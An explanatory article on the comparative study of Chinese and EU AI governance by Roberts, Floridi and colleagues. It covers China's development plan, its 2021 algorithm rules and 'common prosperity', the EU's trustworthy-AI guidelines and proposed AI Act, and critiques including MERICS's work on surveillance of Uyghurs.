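# "Governing artificial intelligence in China and the European Union": the comparison by Roberts, Floridi and colleagues

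## Chinese and European AI policy, 2017 to early 2022

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (2021), by Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, compares the AI strategies of China and the EU, meaning the official plans, principles, funding and rules that each uses to steer the development and use of AI. Its seven authors, most of them at the University of Oxford, posted a first version in March 2021 and revised it until September 2022, when it appeared online in the journal *The Information Society*. At the time, the EU's AI Act was still a proposal and China had only just issued its first general rules on recommendation algorithms, so the article compares two strategies that were still being developed.

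### China's development plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's chief administrative body, issued the country's national AI strategy, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP). In earlier documents, such as the "Internet+" guidelines of 2015, the government had treated AI as one useful technology among many. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one while more than 280 million people in China watched live. *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by most of the same team (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues), lists the match among the causes of the government's growing interest in AI and reports that two government insiders called it a "Sputnik moment".

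The State Council set targets for three dates. The targets below are from the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project now at Stanford University that translates Chinese technology policy.

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
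| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of laws and norms; a capacity to assess and control AI's security |
| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications; China as the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan (about $147 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, norms and policies |

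The drafters wanted AI used in factories, farms, hospitals, courts and the armed forces, and in "social governance", roughly the management of public order and public services. They expected AI to detect changes in "group cognition" early enough for officials to act. The dangers they listed included disrupted employment, privacy violations and problems for existing legal concepts. In response, they called for research on liability, codes of conduct for people who design AI products, and early safety laws for driverless cars and service robots. They also acknowledged that China had produced few major original results in basic theory and lagged in high-end chips.

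Many bodies share the work of implementation. A leading group on science and technology reform coordinates from the top. The Ministry of Science and Technology houses the office that implements the plan. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wrote a three-year action plan for the period to 2020, which includes some concrete metrics, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) notes. In their earlier paper, Roberts and colleagues describe the AIDP as a highly incentivised "wish list" rather than a central directive, with companies and local governments expected to do most of the innovating.

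Provincial politicians serve short terms and win promotion on economic performance, so they are drawn to projects that fit a national plan. The city of Tianjin set up a $5 billion AI fund at about the time the AIDP came out. The government also named companies as "national champions" in particular fields: Baidu for autonomous driving, Alibaba for smart cities and Tencent for computer vision in medical diagnosis. A champion agrees to work on the state's aims and in return gets preference in bidding for contracts, easier finance and sometimes protection of its market share. Rivals can still compete in a champion's field. For example, all of the champions were developing smart-city technology, which was nominally Alibaba's field.

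In March 2019 the science ministry set up an expert committee on AI governance. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists its seven members: five academics, including the chairman, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and one person each from the retailer JD.com and the computer-vision company Megvii. On 17 June the committee published eight principles for "responsible AI", the first full statement of ethics under the AIDP. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), they are harmony and friendliness; fairness and justice; inclusivity and sharing; respect for privacy; security and controllability; shared responsibility; open collaboration; and agile governance, which means adjusting the rules as the technology and its risks change.

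Many of the committee's principles resemble the EU's. The committee asked developers to remove bias from data and algorithms, to let people revoke consent to the use of their personal data, and to respect human rights, though it put human rights in the same clause as "safeguarding societal security". Under inclusivity, it also asked that AI narrow the gaps between regions and that companies avoid monopolies over data and platforms. It did not set penalties or name a body to enforce the principles.

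### Common prosperity

Regional gaps and monopolies became a national theme in 2021 under the slogan "common prosperity", which the Chinese leadership uses for spreading wealth more evenly and curbing the excesses of private business. President Xi Jinping gave the fullest official account of it in a speech to the Party's Central Financial and Economic Commission on 17 August 2021. In the English text, *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (Xi, 2022), he describes material and non-material prosperity for everyone and rules out both prosperity for a minority and "rigid egalitarianism".

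Common prosperity, like the AIDP, has dated stages. By the end of 2025 the gaps in income and consumption should be narrowing. By 2035 everyone should have fair access to basic public services, and by the middle of the century China should have "basically achieved" common prosperity, with the remaining gaps inside "an appropriate range" that Xi did not quantify. The means are taxes, social insurance, transfers to poorer regions and donations from the rich, which should enlarge the middle-income group. Xi also warned against promises the state could not keep and against a welfare system that encourages idleness. The goal has a non-material side too, which includes education in patriotism and socialist values.

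In the speech, Xi also called for opposition to the "disorderly expansion of capital", stricter anti-monopoly oversight and lists restricting access to sensitive fields. In the same passage, he asked officials to energise entrepreneurs. A campaign to rein in companies was already well under way. The Hindu described antitrust investigations of Alibaba and Tencent, an overhaul of private education and pressure on the gaming industry. Technology companies responded by pledging billions of dollars to charity, according to Quartz's *Lying flat is not in Xi Jinping's vision for China*.

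Xi did not mention AI by name. He came closest when he said that the latest technological revolution had had some bad effects on jobs and incomes. Common prosperity is relevant to AI mainly because the companies under pressure in 2021 were also among China's main AI developers, and two of them were national champions under the AIDP.

### The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms

On 31 December 2021 four Chinese bodies jointly issued binding rules on "recommendation" algorithms in online services, effective 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, coordinates the work; the other three are the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. Their local offices supervise companies in their own areas. The rules cover more than the word "recommendation" suggests, including search filters, rankings, personalised feeds, synthetic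 content and the systems that assign jobs to platform workers such as couriers (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2022).

Some of the companies' duties concern content. Companies must uphold "mainstream value orientations", prominently display approved material on front pages and in lists of trending topics, stop and report unlawful information, and label synthetic material before it circulates further. News services need a permit and may not generate fake news. Other duties concern commercial conduct and the algorithms themselves. Companies must check their models regularly, may not design them to cause addiction or excessive spending, and may not fake likes, manipulate rankings or use algorithms to obstruct competitors.

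Services must also undergo a security assessment if they have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that opinions can spread or people can organise through them. Within ten working days of launch, the company must file details of the algorithm with the CAC, including its type, its field of use and the company's own assessment of it. The authorities then issue a filing number, which the company must display.

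Users gain a set of rights against the company:

- The company must tell them that it uses a recommendation algorithm and publish its basic principles and purpose.
- They can have results that do not target their personal characteristics, or switch recommendations off.
- They can choose or delete the tags by which the company profiles them.
- Where an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests, the company owes them an explanation and bears liability.
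- They must have a convenient way to complain and get a reply.

Companies may not steer minors towards online addiction or use a customer's habits to charge that customer an unreasonably different price. They must also help older people avoid fraud, and must protect platform workers' pay and rest.

Unless another law sets its own penalty, the rules punish many breaches with a warning and an order to fix the problem, followed in serious cases by a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,600 to $16,000). In the final text, the regulators added the passages on older users, fake news and competition, and removed the draft's explicit ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

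### The EU's strategy and the idea of fundamental rights

The EU began its AI policy nine months after the AIDP, partly in response to it. On 25 April 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the policy paper *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. The paper noted China's aim of global leadership by 2030 and put private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The Commission set itself three aims: to raise technological capacity and the use of AI across the economy, to prepare workers and schools for the changes, and to ensure an ethical and legal framework in line with the EU's values and its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

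Most of the money was for the first aim. The Commission raised its own spending on AI research to about €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, an increase of around 70%. It wanted public and private investment across the EU to total at least €20 billion by the end of 2020 and to exceed €20 billion a year over the following decade. Most of this had to come from member states and companies, which the Commission could encourage but not compel to invest. Member states were also responsible for education and labour policy, the substance of the second aim. The Commission therefore relied on joint plans. In April 2018, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation, and all member states had signed by the time of the coordinated plan that followed.

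The third aim rests on the concept of fundamental rights, the individual rights that EU law protects, such as privacy, non-discrimination and free expression. The Charter gathers them in one text. According to the Commission's summary, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168*, it covers personal, civic, political, economic and social rights. It binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Judges can annul an EU measure that breaches it. Lawmakers may limit most of the rights, but only if the limit has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. Because the Charter is addressed mainly to public authorities, the EU usually needs ordinary legislation to turn a right into a duty for companies, as the General Data Protection Regulation of 2018 did for personal data.

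Common prosperity describes how wealth should be distributed across a whole society. China's leadership sets the stages and judges the progress, and no individual can go to court for a share. A fundamental right, by contrast, belongs to an individual, who can invoke it against the majority's wishes. The two still overlap in content, since the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights covers social security and working conditions, and China's algorithm rules let individual users demand certain things from companies.

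The Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group in June 2018 to work out what the EU's values required of AI. According to Ní Cheallacháin's *An EU Approach to AI*, the group had 52 members from industry, academia and civil society. It took more than 500 comments on a first draft and presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and lists seven requirements it must meet: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The guidelines were voluntary, like the Chinese principles of two months later, but the group added a checklist for developers. Organisations tried out the checklist until December 2019, and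 the group issued the final version in July 2020. In a second document, in June 2019, the group made 33 recommendations on policy and investment to the EU and its member states.

### The AI Act as the Commission proposed it

On 21 April 2021 the Commission moved from guidelines to legislation by proposing an AI Act. In *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), it described the proposal as the "first-ever legal framework on AI" and presented it alongside a new coordinated plan on investment. The opening recital, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* reproduces, combines the aim of a better-functioning internal market, where one set of rules lets AI products cross borders freely, with the aim of a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

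Lawyers call the proposed AI Act horizontal because it covers most uses of AI, while the Chinese algorithm rules are vertical because they cover one family of services. The Commission graded the Act's duties by risk so that a spam filter would not be treated like a surgical robot. eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out the four risk levels.

The Commission proposed to ban systems in the top category, unacceptable risk. Its examples included "social scoring" by governments. The announcement, as reprinted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, also listed talking toys that encourage children to behave dangerously. (The AIDP had called for a new social credit system built with the help of AI, though in China that term also covers blacklists of court debtors and records of companies' compliance, among other things.) High-risk systems, such as those that run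 critical infrastructure, would be legal, but before putting them on the market, providers would have to manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Limited-risk systems would have to meet transparency requirements, so that people talking to a chatbot, for example, would know that it is a machine. The Commission proposed no new obligations for minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters.

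The Commission could only propose the law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had to agree on a text. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* briefing describes the two as "on equal footing". Once adopted, the law would apply directly in every member state without separate national legislation. National authorities would do most of the enforcement, and the European Audiovisual Observatory explained that each member state would have to designate them.

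Passing an EU law takes longer than issuing a joint order from four Chinese regulators. The Council's presidency circulated a compromise text on 29 November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. When the Chinese algorithm rules took effect on 1 March 2022, the Parliament had not yet published its draft report on the Act.

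## How the Oxford authors compared the two strategies, 2021 to 2022

Roberts and colleagues compare what each strategy aims to achieve, how it promotes AI in the public and private sectors, and whom policymakers intend to benefit. They conclude that China has focused mainly on innovation, with a more recent emphasis on "common prosperity", while the EU has sought ethical outcomes by protecting fundamental rights. They also suggest what each side could learn from the other.

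The article's abstract gives these answers only in brief, so the evidence on each side comes here from two companion studies. Six of the article's seven authors wrote *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, and five worked on *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021), which compares the EU with the United States. Neither study compares China with the EU at length, and their findings are not necessarily the article's.

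### Eighteen months of revision

The authors posted their first version on SSRN, an online repository for research papers, and kept revising it for almost eighteen months. Much of the policy they were comparing appeared during that time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2021 | The authors post the first version |
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 17 August 2021 | Xi Jinping gives his speech on common prosperity |
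| 29 November 2021 | The Council's presidency circulates a compromise text of the AI Act |
| 31 December 2021 | Four Chinese regulators issue the rules on recommendation algorithms |
| 1 March 2022 | The algorithm rules take effect |
| 11 September 2022 | The authors post their last revision |

The first version appeared four weeks before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. In March 2021 the EU's ethical requirements for AI were still voluntary guidelines, and the main binding protection was its general law on personal data. The draft law, which included bans and fines, gave much stronger grounds for describing the EU's strategy by its protection of fundamental rights.

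The "more recent emphasis" on common prosperity in China probably entered the article during revision, since the slogan became prominent only in 2021. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment on 4 January 2022, Sheehan (2022) described a series of Chinese policy documents and announcements from the previous six months, and expected the government's three approaches to shape the regulation of algorithms in China and abroad. SSRN gives the date of writing as "01 09, 2022", which could mean 9 January or 1 September. Chinese regulators had already issued the algorithm rules by either date.

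The China study is older, and its evidence runs to about April 2020, before the common prosperity campaign and the algorithm rules. It therefore supports the claim that China puts innovation first much better than it supports the claim about common prosperity.

### Reading a "Good AI Society" from policy documents

The authors use "Good AI Society" to mean a government's long-term vision of the role AI should play in society. Taddeo and Floridi had used the idea in 2018, in an article with Corinne Cath and others on the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom. They found that all three governments had addressed ethical, social and economic questions, but none had said what kind of society it wanted AI to help build.

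In the EU–US study, Roberts and colleagues return to the question with newer documents. They note that most earlier comparisons measured capacity, meaning investment, data, hardware and talent. They instead use the policy documents to identify each government's vision, consider what the government gives up by pursuing it, and check how far it is being carried out.

Roberts, Floridi and colleagues take a position they call ethical pluralism on what counts as good. They hold that many visions can be valid, provided that each rests on values that people regard as desirable both nationally and internationally. They reject the view that only one vision can be valid, and also the view that nobody can justifiably criticise another society's vision. They think democracy, justice, privacy, human rights and environmental protection are likely to qualify as such values. Societies may interpret and rank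 these values differently, much as households around the world use 15 types of electrical plug that all do the same job.

The authors acknowledge that pluralism does not settle which interpretation is better, so they try to understand each vision and then judge it by moral reasoning from their own ethical perspective. Their perspective matters little when they compare the EU with the United States, since both governments profess democracy and the rule of law. It would matter more for China, because a list that begins with democracy puts a one-party state at a disadvantage.

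The China study has a similar problem. Roberts and colleagues try to explain Chinese policy from both Chinese and Western perspectives, but they evaluate it by human rights. They regard these rights as universal and cite arguments from Confucian thought to support that view. A reader who disagrees can still use their description of Chinese policy without accepting their evaluation of it.

They describe China's strategy using what they call a "policy-first" approach, which starts from the problems that officials hope AI will solve and uses the AIDP as its framework. They argue that a list of the technologies in which China invests would soon be out of date and would not explain why China wants a strong AI sector. To reduce the risk of mistaking the plan for what happens, they also look at how companies, courts and local governments responded.

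### What each strategy aims at

In the AIDP, China expected AI to help in international competition, economic growth and social governance, and Roberts and colleagues examine the reasons for each expectation. China's military budget was $175 billion in 2019, about a third of what the United States was spending. Since the late 1990s China has therefore looked for "trump-card" weapons, unorthodox technologies that exploit an opponent's weaknesses, and its military leaders saw AI as a chance to overtake the United States. Chinese officials also worried about an arms race. But the ban on lethal autonomous weapons that China supported covered only their use, leaving countries free to develop and produce them, and China's definition of autonomy included only fully autonomous weapons.

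China's economic motive was to find new sources of growth. By 2012 its labour force had almost stopped growing, and the shift from farming to manufacturing was largely complete. The accounting firm PwC estimated that AI could raise China's GDP by up to 26% by 2030, more than any other country's. But automation could also displace a fifth of manufacturing jobs by then. In the southern city of Dongguan alone, robots had reportedly replaced 200,000 workers. China was improving its technical education but ranked low internationally for retraining workers, and the authors expected AI to worsen inequality.

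That finding helps to explain how common prosperity could follow a strategy built on innovation. The leadership had also been concerned about uneven growth before the 2021 campaign. At the Party congress in 2017, Xi said that China's "principal contradiction" now lay between "unbalanced and inadequate development" and people's growing need for a better life. The authors read this as part of a broader shift towards dealing with the consequences of economic liberalisation. Common prosperity gave that concern more force and meant tougher treatment for technology companies.

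Under social governance, officials hoped AI would help with an ageing population, pollution and weak public services. They also wanted to improve citizens' moral conduct, which the Chinese government considers part of its job. The authors found social credit to be a patchwork of separate schemes, some run with little more than pen and paper. A scheme in Fuzhou scored people partly on whether they were hard-working and conscientious. The authors were more alarmed by Xinjiang, where the authorities used facial recognition and phone apps to track the Uyghur population.

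The EU wanted economic growth too, but Roberts and colleagues say its aims are coherent because they are founded on values such as human dignity, privacy and democracy. They add that Europeans expect individual rights to promote collective wellbeing, not only to protect people from interference. Simply contrasting an individualist Europe with a collectivist China would therefore misrepresent the European side.

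The authors found several gaps in the EU's vision. The Commission wanted AI to help the environment but did not address the emissions from training AI models. The draft AI Act covered recommender systems that manipulate individuals, but not the possibility that such systems polarise public debate. The authors also wanted a right to group privacy, to protect people as members of groups as well as individually. These are all collective harms, which a strategy that starts from individual rights can easily miss.

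The EU also had no developed position on military AI, a major part of China's strategy. The draft AI Act excluded military uses, although several member states' armed forces were already developing AI. The EU did have ambitions abroad. Its rules would apply to foreign companies that sold AI systems in its market, and other countries might copy them, as some had copied its data protection law. EU leaders also spoke of "digital sovereignty", broadly the ability to decide their own digital future without depending on American and Chinese companies. The authors thought the goal too vague to guide policy, because nobody had said clearly whom the EU wanted independence from or how much was possible.

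### How each government promotes AI

Roberts and colleagues thought China's choice of AI "national champions" might not stifle competition, although such favouritism had helped large firms dominate their sectors in the past. The AI champions were already successful internationally before the government selected them, and start-ups could also get subsidies, often for work in the same fields. At Zhongguancun Innovation Town, for example, start-ups could use a subsidised workspace built for them.

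Leaving so much to companies and local officials also had drawbacks. Companies could follow only the parts of the plan that suited them. Nobody effectively reviewed local spending, and local politicians expected the central government to rescue failed projects. The authors compare this with the ports that coastal provinces had built for prestige, which left China with too much port capacity. A large local AI fund is therefore evidence that officials wanted to follow the plan, but not that they spent the money well.

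The courts are the study's most detailed public-sector example. In 2015 the Supreme People's Court told judges to refer to similar cases in their reasoning. Some courts then introduced software that finds such cases, and the High People's Court in Hainan encouraged lower courts to use it. Other systems compare a judgment with those in similar cases and alert the judge's superiors if it deviates from them. The aim was to reduce inconsistency and corruption, but users found the technology too imprecise, and some legal scholars objected that it would damage judges' reasoning. As of April 2020 the government had not chosen a national champion for this work.

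A large share of public investment went to surveillance. China had about half of the world's smart cities, and most of the resources for developing them had gone into technologies such as facial recognition and cloud computing for policing. Public bodies were both buying AI and sponsoring it, which makes it hard to separate China's support for innovation from its use of AI for control.

The EU relied on funding, training and legislation. In the EU–US study, Roberts and colleagues cite a pledge of €150 million for AI companies from the European Investment Bank and the European Investment Fund. The pledge is small next to the $5 billion fund in Tianjin, but it was only one of many European programmes. Critics thought the EU's total funding was too low compared with that of the United States and China. Others objected to what the EU funded, because its Horizon 2020 research programme had paid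 for several law-enforcement projects that might threaten the rights the EU wanted to protect.

EU legislation could help or hinder companies. The Commission proposed fines of up to 6% of global turnover or €30 million, and a definition of AI broad enough to include statistical methods, so the law might cover software that few people would call AI. The proposed ban on harmful manipulation might even extend to ordinary recommender systems, which the authors thought would be disproportionate. But they also argued that clear rules could encourage ethical innovation if the EU enforced them properly.

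They also saw ways the law might do too little. The proposed ban on real-time biometric surveillance had exceptions for missing children, terrorist threats and serious crimes. Most providers of high-risk systems would check their own compliance, probably by following standards from European standards bodies, where interest groups find it hard to take part. These checks might not be reliable, since over half of the small companies in a 2019 survey had not complied with the EU's data protection rules. The authors concluded that protection from high-risk systems would depend heavily on how standards bodies interpreted the law and how well companies policed themselves.

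### Whom the policies benefit

Roberts and colleagues examine this question for China through privacy and medicine, where the ethical debate was most developed. In 2018 Robin Li, a co-founder of Baidu, said that Chinese people were often willing to trade privacy for convenience, safety and efficiency. The remark drew anger on Chinese social media. In one survey, 54% of respondents called personal data breaches a severe problem, and in another, 85% had experienced a data leak.

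The government responded with a national privacy standard in May 2018. Its definition of sensitive personal information was in some respects broader than the EU's. The standard was voluntary but had some force in practice, and the authorities made Baidu and Alipay overhaul their data policies for failing to respect its spirit. It also contained broad exceptions for security, health and "significant public interests". The authors conclude that China was protecting people as consumers, against companies, but not as citizens, against the state. (China passed a binding Personal Information Protection Law in August 2021, after the period the study covers.)

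EU law also lets organisations process personal data in the public interest, and the authors admit that it defines the term poorly. They see the courts as the crucial difference. European judges can interpret the exception and review whether a law is permissible, while in China the legislature supervises the courts and, in practice, the Party controls them. This argument is stronger than a comparison of the two texts, which can look quite similar. MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, likewise finds genuine concern for AI ethics in China alongside mass surveillance and ethnic profiling.

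In medicine, the authors found that Chinese policy prioritized population health, while Western countries emphasized the individual patient more. Their main example is WeDoctor, a Tencent-backed company. It was one of 130 companies that signed agreements with local governments, under which people in rural areas received free check-ups, including blood tests and heart readings. The system linked the results to each patient's identification number and uploaded them to WeDoctor's cloud without the patient's consent. WeDoctor then used the data to train its AI products, including a system that suggests diagnoses and treatments to village doctors.

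The authors present the case for this practice fairly. China had about 1.8 doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.4 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Another argument is the "duty of easy rescue", a duty to help others when doing so poses little threat to oneself. Sharing medical data under strict security rules might qualify.

They still reject the argument. They say that a society that puts too much weight on individual choice can correct this if its members agree to share more, whereas a purely collective approach overrides individual rights too readily and is hard to reverse. They may underestimate how difficult it is to collect consent, especially in places with few doctors. People who refuse may also differ medically from those who agree, which would make the data less useful. These problems are a reason to put more effort into asking for consent, but they do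 not show that WeDoctor was entitled not to ask.

The authors also doubted that China's poorer patients would benefit equally. Another company, Ping An Good Doctor, had as many as 1,000 unstaffed "one-minute clinics", where a patient enters symptoms and gets an automated diagnosis. If such services spread, people who could pay might see a human doctor while everyone else got an automated diagnosis.

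Roberts and colleagues wrote that the EU's strategy was meant to benefit individual citizens, whereas the United States gave priority to national competitiveness. They judged the EU's domestic approach "ethically superior" to the American one because it put citizens' rights first and would back them with enforceable law. Roberts and Floridi (2021) warned in *The EU and the US*, a short summary of the study, that the AI Act could still be weakened before it passed. American technology companies had become the biggest spenders on lobbying in Brussels, and Facebook had told the Commission that many of the requirements were not feasible.

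The verdict that the EU's strategy is superior came from a comparison with the United States and does not necessarily apply to China. The abstract of the China–EU article does not rank the two strategies and includes recommendations for both sides.

Some Europeans also stood to benefit more than others. France, Germany and Sweden added substantial money of their own, but most countries in eastern and southern Europe had no AI strategy. Finland ranked 55 places above Croatia in one index of governments' readiness for AI. The draft AI Act would give people the same legal protection across the EU but could not equalise investment or jobs. Roberts and colleagues also argued that the EU's shortage of leading technology companies weakened its ability to protect its values. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, EU countries had struggled to develop and use contact-tracing apps of their own.

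## The authors' recommendations and other comparisons, 2021 to 2025

### Learning without agreement

Roberts and colleagues consider where China and the EU could "learn from and improve upon each other's approaches" to reach more ethical outcomes, and they make recommendations to policymakers on both sides. The article's abstract does not list the recommendations, but the gaps that the team found in its companion studies suggest that the EU might learn from China about addressing collective harms and building industrial capacity. China might learn how to protect citizens against the state, more from Europe's courts than from its ethical principles.

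Advice of this kind is to pursue mutual learning, in which each government improves its own policy by studying the other's, without having to sign anything or trust the other. Cooperation means joint action, such as shared standards or research projects, and it leaves each side partly dependent on what the other does with the results. Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* (2023) treats the two separately. It recommends that Western governments learn from China's experience and also explore whether any global consensus on AI rules is possible. China had already decided questions that Western policymakers were still debating, such as whether to license AI and whether to have a single regulator. Other governments can study the results whatever they think of the Communist Party.

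Chinese scholars were already learning from Europe in this way. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of Chinese academic writing, found that 110 of the publications it sampled, or 42%, referred to ethical guidelines. Of these, 43 referred to the EU's data protection regulation and 40 to the guidelines of its High-Level Expert Group. Only 21 referred to the eight principles that China's own expert committee had published in 2019, fewer than the 37 that mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. These references show that European ideas reached China without any agreement between the governments, although scholars can refer to a document without endorsing it and do not write the regulations.

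Nesta, a British innovation foundation, published a collection of essays on lessons from AI in China's public sector, some of which Roberts and colleagues cite. Its first lesson is that local experiments drive rapid development, because Chinese local governments can try out new uses of AI and form partnerships with companies and universities. Ma, a researcher at Peking University, likewise found that China's central regulators mix restrictive rules with supportive ones, while local rules are mainly supportive. However, the Oxford team's own China study found that nobody effectively reviewed local spending, so a European government that adopted this approach would have to add its own review.

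### Horizontal and vertical regulation

*Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023) addresses third countries that are drafting their own rules. It starts from the choice between one horizontal law, which the EU leans towards, and separate vertical rules, which China leans towards. Neither follows its approach strictly.

By February 2023 China had separate rules for recommendation algorithms and for "deep synthesis", the generation or alteration of content such as images and voices. The recommendation rules forbid companies from overloading delivery workers, and the deep synthesis rules require them to get consent from people whose face or voice they manipulate. Neither duty would make sense for the other technology, and either would be hard to write into a general law. But separate rules can go out of date quickly or accumulate into a patchwork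 that is expensive to comply with.

Chinese regulators partly avoid the first problem by writing some duties very vaguely. Companies must, for instance, "vigorously disseminate positive energy". O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan point out that such wording shifts power from companies to regulators, who can then demand almost any change. The EU could not easily do the same, because its Charter sets conditions for limiting fundamental rights.

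The algorithm registry, which serves several sets of rules, is the main horizontal element in China's system. The recommendation rules created this central database, and the deep synthesis rules also require developers to file in it. Officials use it to collect information such as the sources of an algorithm's training data and its potential security risks. They also learn from it how companies build and use AI, which regulators elsewhere want to know as well. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan suggest that China could extend the registry to future rules, with either a uniform set of questions or different questions for each application.

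The registry is probably the most transferable idea in the Chinese rules, though a European version would need a different test for who has to file. The Chinese duty applies to organisations whose AI could influence public opinion (EuroHub4Sino, 2024). A diagnostic system used inside one hospital could do serious harm and still not meet that test.

The EU's horizontal law has vertical elements, because standards bodies, courts and national regulators work out what the draft AI Act's general requirements mean for a particular product. Companies get some predictability, and regulators can place a new use of AI in an existing category without a new law. But national regulators may interpret the requirements differently or lack the staff to enforce them. Like the Oxford authors, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan worry about the standards bodies, because industry has historically driven their work.

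O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan conclude that governments should combine horizontal and vertical regulation, and that the right mixture depends on their institutions. A horizontal law needs a legislature that can amend it as the technology changes, and standard-setters that can resist capture by industry. Vertical rules need agencies that coordinate with one another and have enough money and technical expertise. This limits what China and the EU can learn from each other, because a rule that works under one set of institutions may fail under another. The two systems could still become more alike. China issued narrower internet rules before it passed its general Cybersecurity Law, and its AI rules might develop the same way.

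*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) classifies China differently, as a hybrid of the EU and the United States. On this account, China resembles the EU in its top-down guidance and enforcement, and the United States in its decentralised provinces and very competitive local markets. The two classifications are compatible because O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan compare the form of the rules, where China and the EU differ most, while the hybrid description concerns how much the central government directs.

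### Shared principles and common standards

Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compare the ethical principles of Chinese and European expert groups. They are wary of the apparent similarity among the world's many AI codes and of the consensus people read into them, since even a doctrine that aspires to be universal, such as Kant's ethics of duty, is not universal in practice. They nevertheless regard the two sets of principles as complementary and propose international standards. This proposal for cooperation goes much further than the learning that Roberts and colleagues speak of.

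Both lists include privacy, but Fung and Etienne observe that the Chinese principle applies to companies and not to the state. Two governments could therefore sign a standard on "privacy" and still protect people from different things.

Narrower technical standards look more promising. Seaman, in *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*, agrees that the two sides' priorities diverge. The EU wants standards that help companies comply with the AI Act, while China wants to lead the world in standardisation and to balance control against innovation and competitiveness. Seaman still thinks they need common basic technical standards to cooperate on AI safety and avoid drifting into separate technological systems. In *The AI Global Order*, Burnay and Circiumaru also find that the EU and China have similar lofty objectives, but they expect severe fragmentation. Their forecast is a reason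 for caution about Fung and Etienne's proposal, because governments can agree on objectives and still disagree about who sets the standards or whom those standards protect.

### Surveillance and official statements

The main objection to taking China's ethical statements at face value comes from *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by the Berlin institute MERICS. The institute does find real concern about AI ethics among Chinese scholars, companies and citizens, and some of it has had results. In 2019 a man sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing facial recognition at its entrance, and won. That August, the face-swapping app ZAO caused an outcry over privacy. Regulators ordered its parent company to take corrective action, and soon afterwards the authorities required online services to label content made with deep learning.

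The same government uses AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. MERICS reports that several video-surveillance projects across China required the ability to detect Uyghurs, and that Alibaba had developed facial recognition software that could do so. It also names Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking minorities. Megvii had a representative on the committee that wrote China's eight principles for responsible AI. The company also set up its own ethics committee, but one of the international members it listed said he had never joined.

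MERICS attributes this to the priorities of China's leaders rather than to simple hypocrisy. They treat national security and stability as the highest collective goods, above privacy and individual rights. In their view, rules that keep AI from harming the majority are consistent with using AI against a population they regard as a terrorist threat. According to MERICS, the expert committee's reference to "human rights" in the official principles does not endorse liberal democratic values, and "societal security" means stability and collective wellbeing as the Party defines them.

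Roberts and colleagues knew about the surveillance, since their article cites reporting on the tracking of Uyghurs and their earlier China study discusses Xinjiang. Comparing stated aims can answer part of the objection, because Chinese documents are fairly open about control. The State Council called for "intelligent monitoring" in the AIDP, and in 2018 a research academy under the industry ministry recommended using AI to automate censorship and the monitoring of public opinion.

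The documents are much less helpful on who is harmed by the policies. A researcher has to look at procurement records and companies' products to learn that a police force wanted a camera system to pick out Uyghurs. The article's question about whom the policies are meant to benefit should be joined by one about whom they target. The abstract's summary of China's strategy fairly describes much of Chinese economic policy, but it leaves out security, which MERICS considers central.

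Official plans can be weak evidence of what officials want. In *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, Hine and Floridi (2022) used software to compare local Chinese AI plans with the national three-year action plan and found more than 400 substantial similarities. Much of this was boilerplate, but Shenzhen and Nansha had copied a whole section on healthcare research, and Guangzhou and Hubei had copied one on building new industries. Hine and Floridi, who both also worked on the China–EU article, suspected that some local governments had written perfunctory plans to show loyalty to the Party.

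European statements need checking against practice too, as the EU's funding of intrusive law-enforcement research shows. MERICS accepts that principles and practice differ everywhere, but considers China exceptional in the scale of its ambition to strengthen authoritarian rule with AI. It still advises the EU to engage with China, since both have an interest in areas such as safe self-driving cars and managing AI's effects on sustainability. But it wants strict ethical standards for joint research, export controls that keep European technology out of abusive projects, and pressure on China to respect the G20's non-binding AI principles, which China has endorsed.

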